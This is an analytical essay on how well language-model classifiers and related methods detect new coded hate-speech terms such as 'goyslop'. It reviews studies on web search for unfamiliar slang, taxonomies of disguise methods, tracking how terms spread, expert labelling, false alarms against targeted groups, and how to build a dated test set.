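Benzoni doesn't test his claim that software comparing the meanings of posts will miss terms such as "goyslop". His study used a language model to identify antisemitic posts, and the model scored an F1 of 0.87. According to ISD's *How the briefings are made*, the model was Anthropic's Claude Haiku, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.85.

Benzoni criticizes software that checks whether posts have similar meanings, whereas ISD gave a language model a definition of antisemitism to apply, so the two contradict each other less than they seem to. A language model can use other details in a post, such as a claim about who is supposedly forcing the food on people.

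The good score is also weak evidence that the classifier can detect new terms, because it could label only posts that ISD had already gathered, mostly by keyword search. The share of all antisemitic posts that the search found is unknown, but if it were 70 per cent, a recall of 0.85 on those posts would mean finding about 60 per cent overall.

Even among the gathered posts, a classifier's average performance can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one antisemitic post in 20 uses a term that looks innocent. A classifier that missed all of these posts but caught 89 per cent of the others would still have a recall of about 0.85. ISD could test Benzoni's argument by labelling a few hundred "goyslop" posts by hand and reporting the classifier's results on them separately.

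Some of those posts would also be hard to classify because they may contain no antisemitic meaning for software to detect, as when someone who has never heard of the conspiracy theory calls a frozen pizza "goyslop". The platform would have to decide whether it objects to the word itself.

A model can also look up a term it doesn't know. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that had missed many toxic Chinese terms, to search the web when a word seemed suspicious. The table gives the percentage of toxic sentences it detected:

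| Version of the model | All terms | Terms the original model knew | Terms it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Trained without search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| Trained with search | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

Most of the improvement came from training, but search helped with unfamiliar terms and improved the explanations. Without search, the model correctly flagged a Chinese phrase meaning "ice deep underground" but explained it as describing a cold personality. The phrase stands for "mentally ill", which sounds similar in Chinese.

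The test favoured search because every toxic meaning in it was already easy to find on Google. A term known only on a small forum might have no explanation that a search would find. With search, a platform can avoid waiting for a newly trained model, but only after someone has written about the term.

### Detecting the method of disguise

The terms change faster than the ways of making them. *Beyond Surface Forms* uses this to help models detect coded language, with a classification of 11 methods and 33 subtypes. One method uses a rule that readers can reverse, such as replacing letters with their positions in the alphabet, which turns AFA ("Anti-Fascist Action") into 161. The researchers put descriptions of the methods into the prompt and asked three models to find coded language in 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts. They compared the results with four earlier classifications and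 with a prompt that had none:

| Model | Accuracy with no classification (%) | With the best earlier one (%) | With the new one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.8 |

The June 2026 abstract reports gains of 4.7 per cent in accuracy and 5.4 per cent in F1 over the best earlier classification. Those figures match the relative gains for GPT-5.4, whose absolute gains were 3.8 and 4.3 percentage points. Sonnet's absolute gains were only 0.9 and 1.3 points.

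The classification also improved results on 800 of the Chinese restaurant reviews in CodedLang, even though the researchers hadn't adapted it to Chinese. This is good evidence that methods of disguise carry over between languages. It is less clear whether they carry over to new terms, because the researchers didn't test posts from a later period.

GPT-5.4 was worst at detecting ordinary words and signs with a new meaning, the group most like the terms in *HALTT*. It detected 71 per cent of the posts containing them, compared with 95 per cent of those using a reversible rule. This is probably because an ordinary word doesn't stand out the way a strange spelling or a row of numbers does.

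The researchers also warn against removing posts automatically on this basis. When GPT-5.4 had to mark the exact coded words, it found more of them with the new classification than with the best earlier one, but a larger share of the words it marked were wrong. Knowing how someone disguised a word also doesn't show whether the post is harmful. People may invent new methods too, and the researchers have no procedure for updating the classification to include them.

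### Following terms and the people who spread them

Benzoni recommends tracking, among other things, the accounts that carry vocabulary from forums to larger sites. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) supports this with a study of slang on Reddit, which found that terms were more likely to spread when the people using them connected different communities.

ISD already does some of this. To find influential accounts that its keywords and classifier might have missed, it checked which accounts known antisemitic accounts interacted with most. ISD's monthly briefing, *Turning the Tide*, follows one procedure in every issue so that readers can compare months, but that procedure starts with a keyword search. If ISD doesn't update the keywords, a shift to new vocabulary could look like a fall in antisemitism.

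Anyone tracking new terms also has to establish which way a word travelled. *Triggered* (2026) compared weekly word use on Stormfront and r/News, a general news forum on Reddit, and tested whether changes in one place helped predict later changes in the other. Most of the links ran from r/News to Stormfront, for words such as "protests" and "armed". This doesn't contradict Benzoni, because these words concern current events, and extremist slang was too rare on r/News to test. But a system that flagged every word shared by a fringe forum and a large site would mostly flag ordinary news vocabulary.

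de Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, developed a way to find a group's own vocabulary from who uses a word and when. de Kock and colleagues later used the method to pick the candidate words that specialists judged for Incels and Stormfront. For Stormfront, the specialists had to judge almost eight words for each real group term. They were asking whether a word suggested that its user belonged to the group. Extremists also have slang for harmless subjects, so someone still has to decide which of the confirmed words are hateful.

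Benzoni's early-warning system has not been tested. Researchers could test it on past data by finding every old forum term that suddenly became popular on X in a given year, such as 2024, and counting how many turned out to be hateful.

### Who can recognise a new term

Every method depends on people who know what the terms mean. When Carpenter and colleagues labelled tweets about drugs, their labeller marked one mentioning "actavis" as unrelated to opioids. All four models classified it as related, and the researchers found that this was probably right, because Actavis used to make a codeine cough syrup that people use as a drug. If the researchers hadn't checked, they would have counted the models' answers as errors.

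Some coded terms take more knowledge to recognise than others. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) analysed 13,780 posts from Reddit discussions about climate that they judged likely to evade moderation. They conclude that readers in general can recognise euphemistic labels, but that only experts recognise harmful misuse of scientific terms. A platform might therefore be able to teach ordinary users to spot some codes and send posts containing others to specialists. The study measured harm partly with a language model, though the model's ratings agreed substantially with those of experts.

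Extra training on extremist posts can give software some of this knowledge, but it improved de Kock and colleagues' results by only a few points. There may be few posts to train on when a term is new, so people who already know the community have an advantage.

### What wider detection costs

Searching more widely for hidden meanings catches more innocent posts, including posts by the people a platform is trying to protect. Ali and colleagues found that a commercial hate speech tool flagged a tweet crediting a disabled Black woman with several inventions. Their own system flagged "typical sigma behavior". They count this as a success because "sigma" was a new toxic term, but many people would call the phrase a joke or mild teasing.

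ISD estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of posts matching its keywords are relevant. If 40 per cent of the posts used to check the classifier were antisemitic, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 7 per cent of the rest. Posts that match such keywords but aren't antisemitic probably include many by Jewish people writing about their own lives, or by people objecting to abuse. The error rate could therefore be low on average but high for Jewish users.

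Cui and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their figures imply that the model with search wrongly flagged only two of 134 harmless sentences containing new expressions. But those expressions seem to be mainly harmless slang, such as "yyds" for "forever the best". The harder test is whether a model that has learned "Android" as an insult wrongly flags ordinary discussion of Android phones.

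*Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that hate speech detectors often misread the slang of particular communities. It suggests making a detector less confident about a word the more its meaning has shifted within a community. This could protect harmless slang, but it could also protect dog whistles, because extremists shift a word's meaning when they turn it into one. The platform would therefore need to know something about the community before applying the rule.

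*Making FETCH! Happen* warns that systems for finding hidden language could expose activists and marginalised groups who use it for protection, and recommends that people review the results. Human review helps only if the reviewers know the community, and it doesn't protect anyone from a government that wants the results. Carpenter and colleagues oppose using their method to censor or prosecute individuals, partly because a post about drugs doesn't prove that its writer takes them.

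### What a dated test set would need

Besides posts newer than every model's training data, a test of whether detection keeps up with language needs a record of when each term first appeared on a forum and when it became common on large platforms. Researchers could then measure how much warning a system gives:

warning time = date the term became common − date the system first flagged it

If "goyslop" became common in November 2025, a system that flagged it in November 2023 would have given two years' warning, and one that flagged it in January 2026 would have been two months late. Systems that search the web would need saved search results from the test date, because a later search might find explanations that didn't exist at the time.

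Choosing the posts is difficult because a keyword search misses unknown terms and a random sample takes a lot of reading. If one post in 200 is hateful and a tenth of those use new terms, researchers would have to read about 200,000 posts to find 100 examples. They could save work by taking more posts from accounts active on both fringe forums and large platforms, and a smaller random sample from everyone else. They would then have to weight the results to reflect how common each kind of post is.

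For each hateful term, a test set should include innocent uses of the same word, posts that quote it to criticise it, and ordinary posts by members of the group it targets. *HALTT*'s paired meanings would be useful for older words such as "curry". Researchers should report false alarms separately for each kind of post, so that a low rate on one kind doesn't hide a high rate on another.

People who know the community where a term began and people from the group it targets should label the posts together, and the test should record where they disagree. They would also have to work quickly, because if a new edition of the test comes out two years after its posts were written, many of its new terms may already be in the training data of the models it is meant to test.
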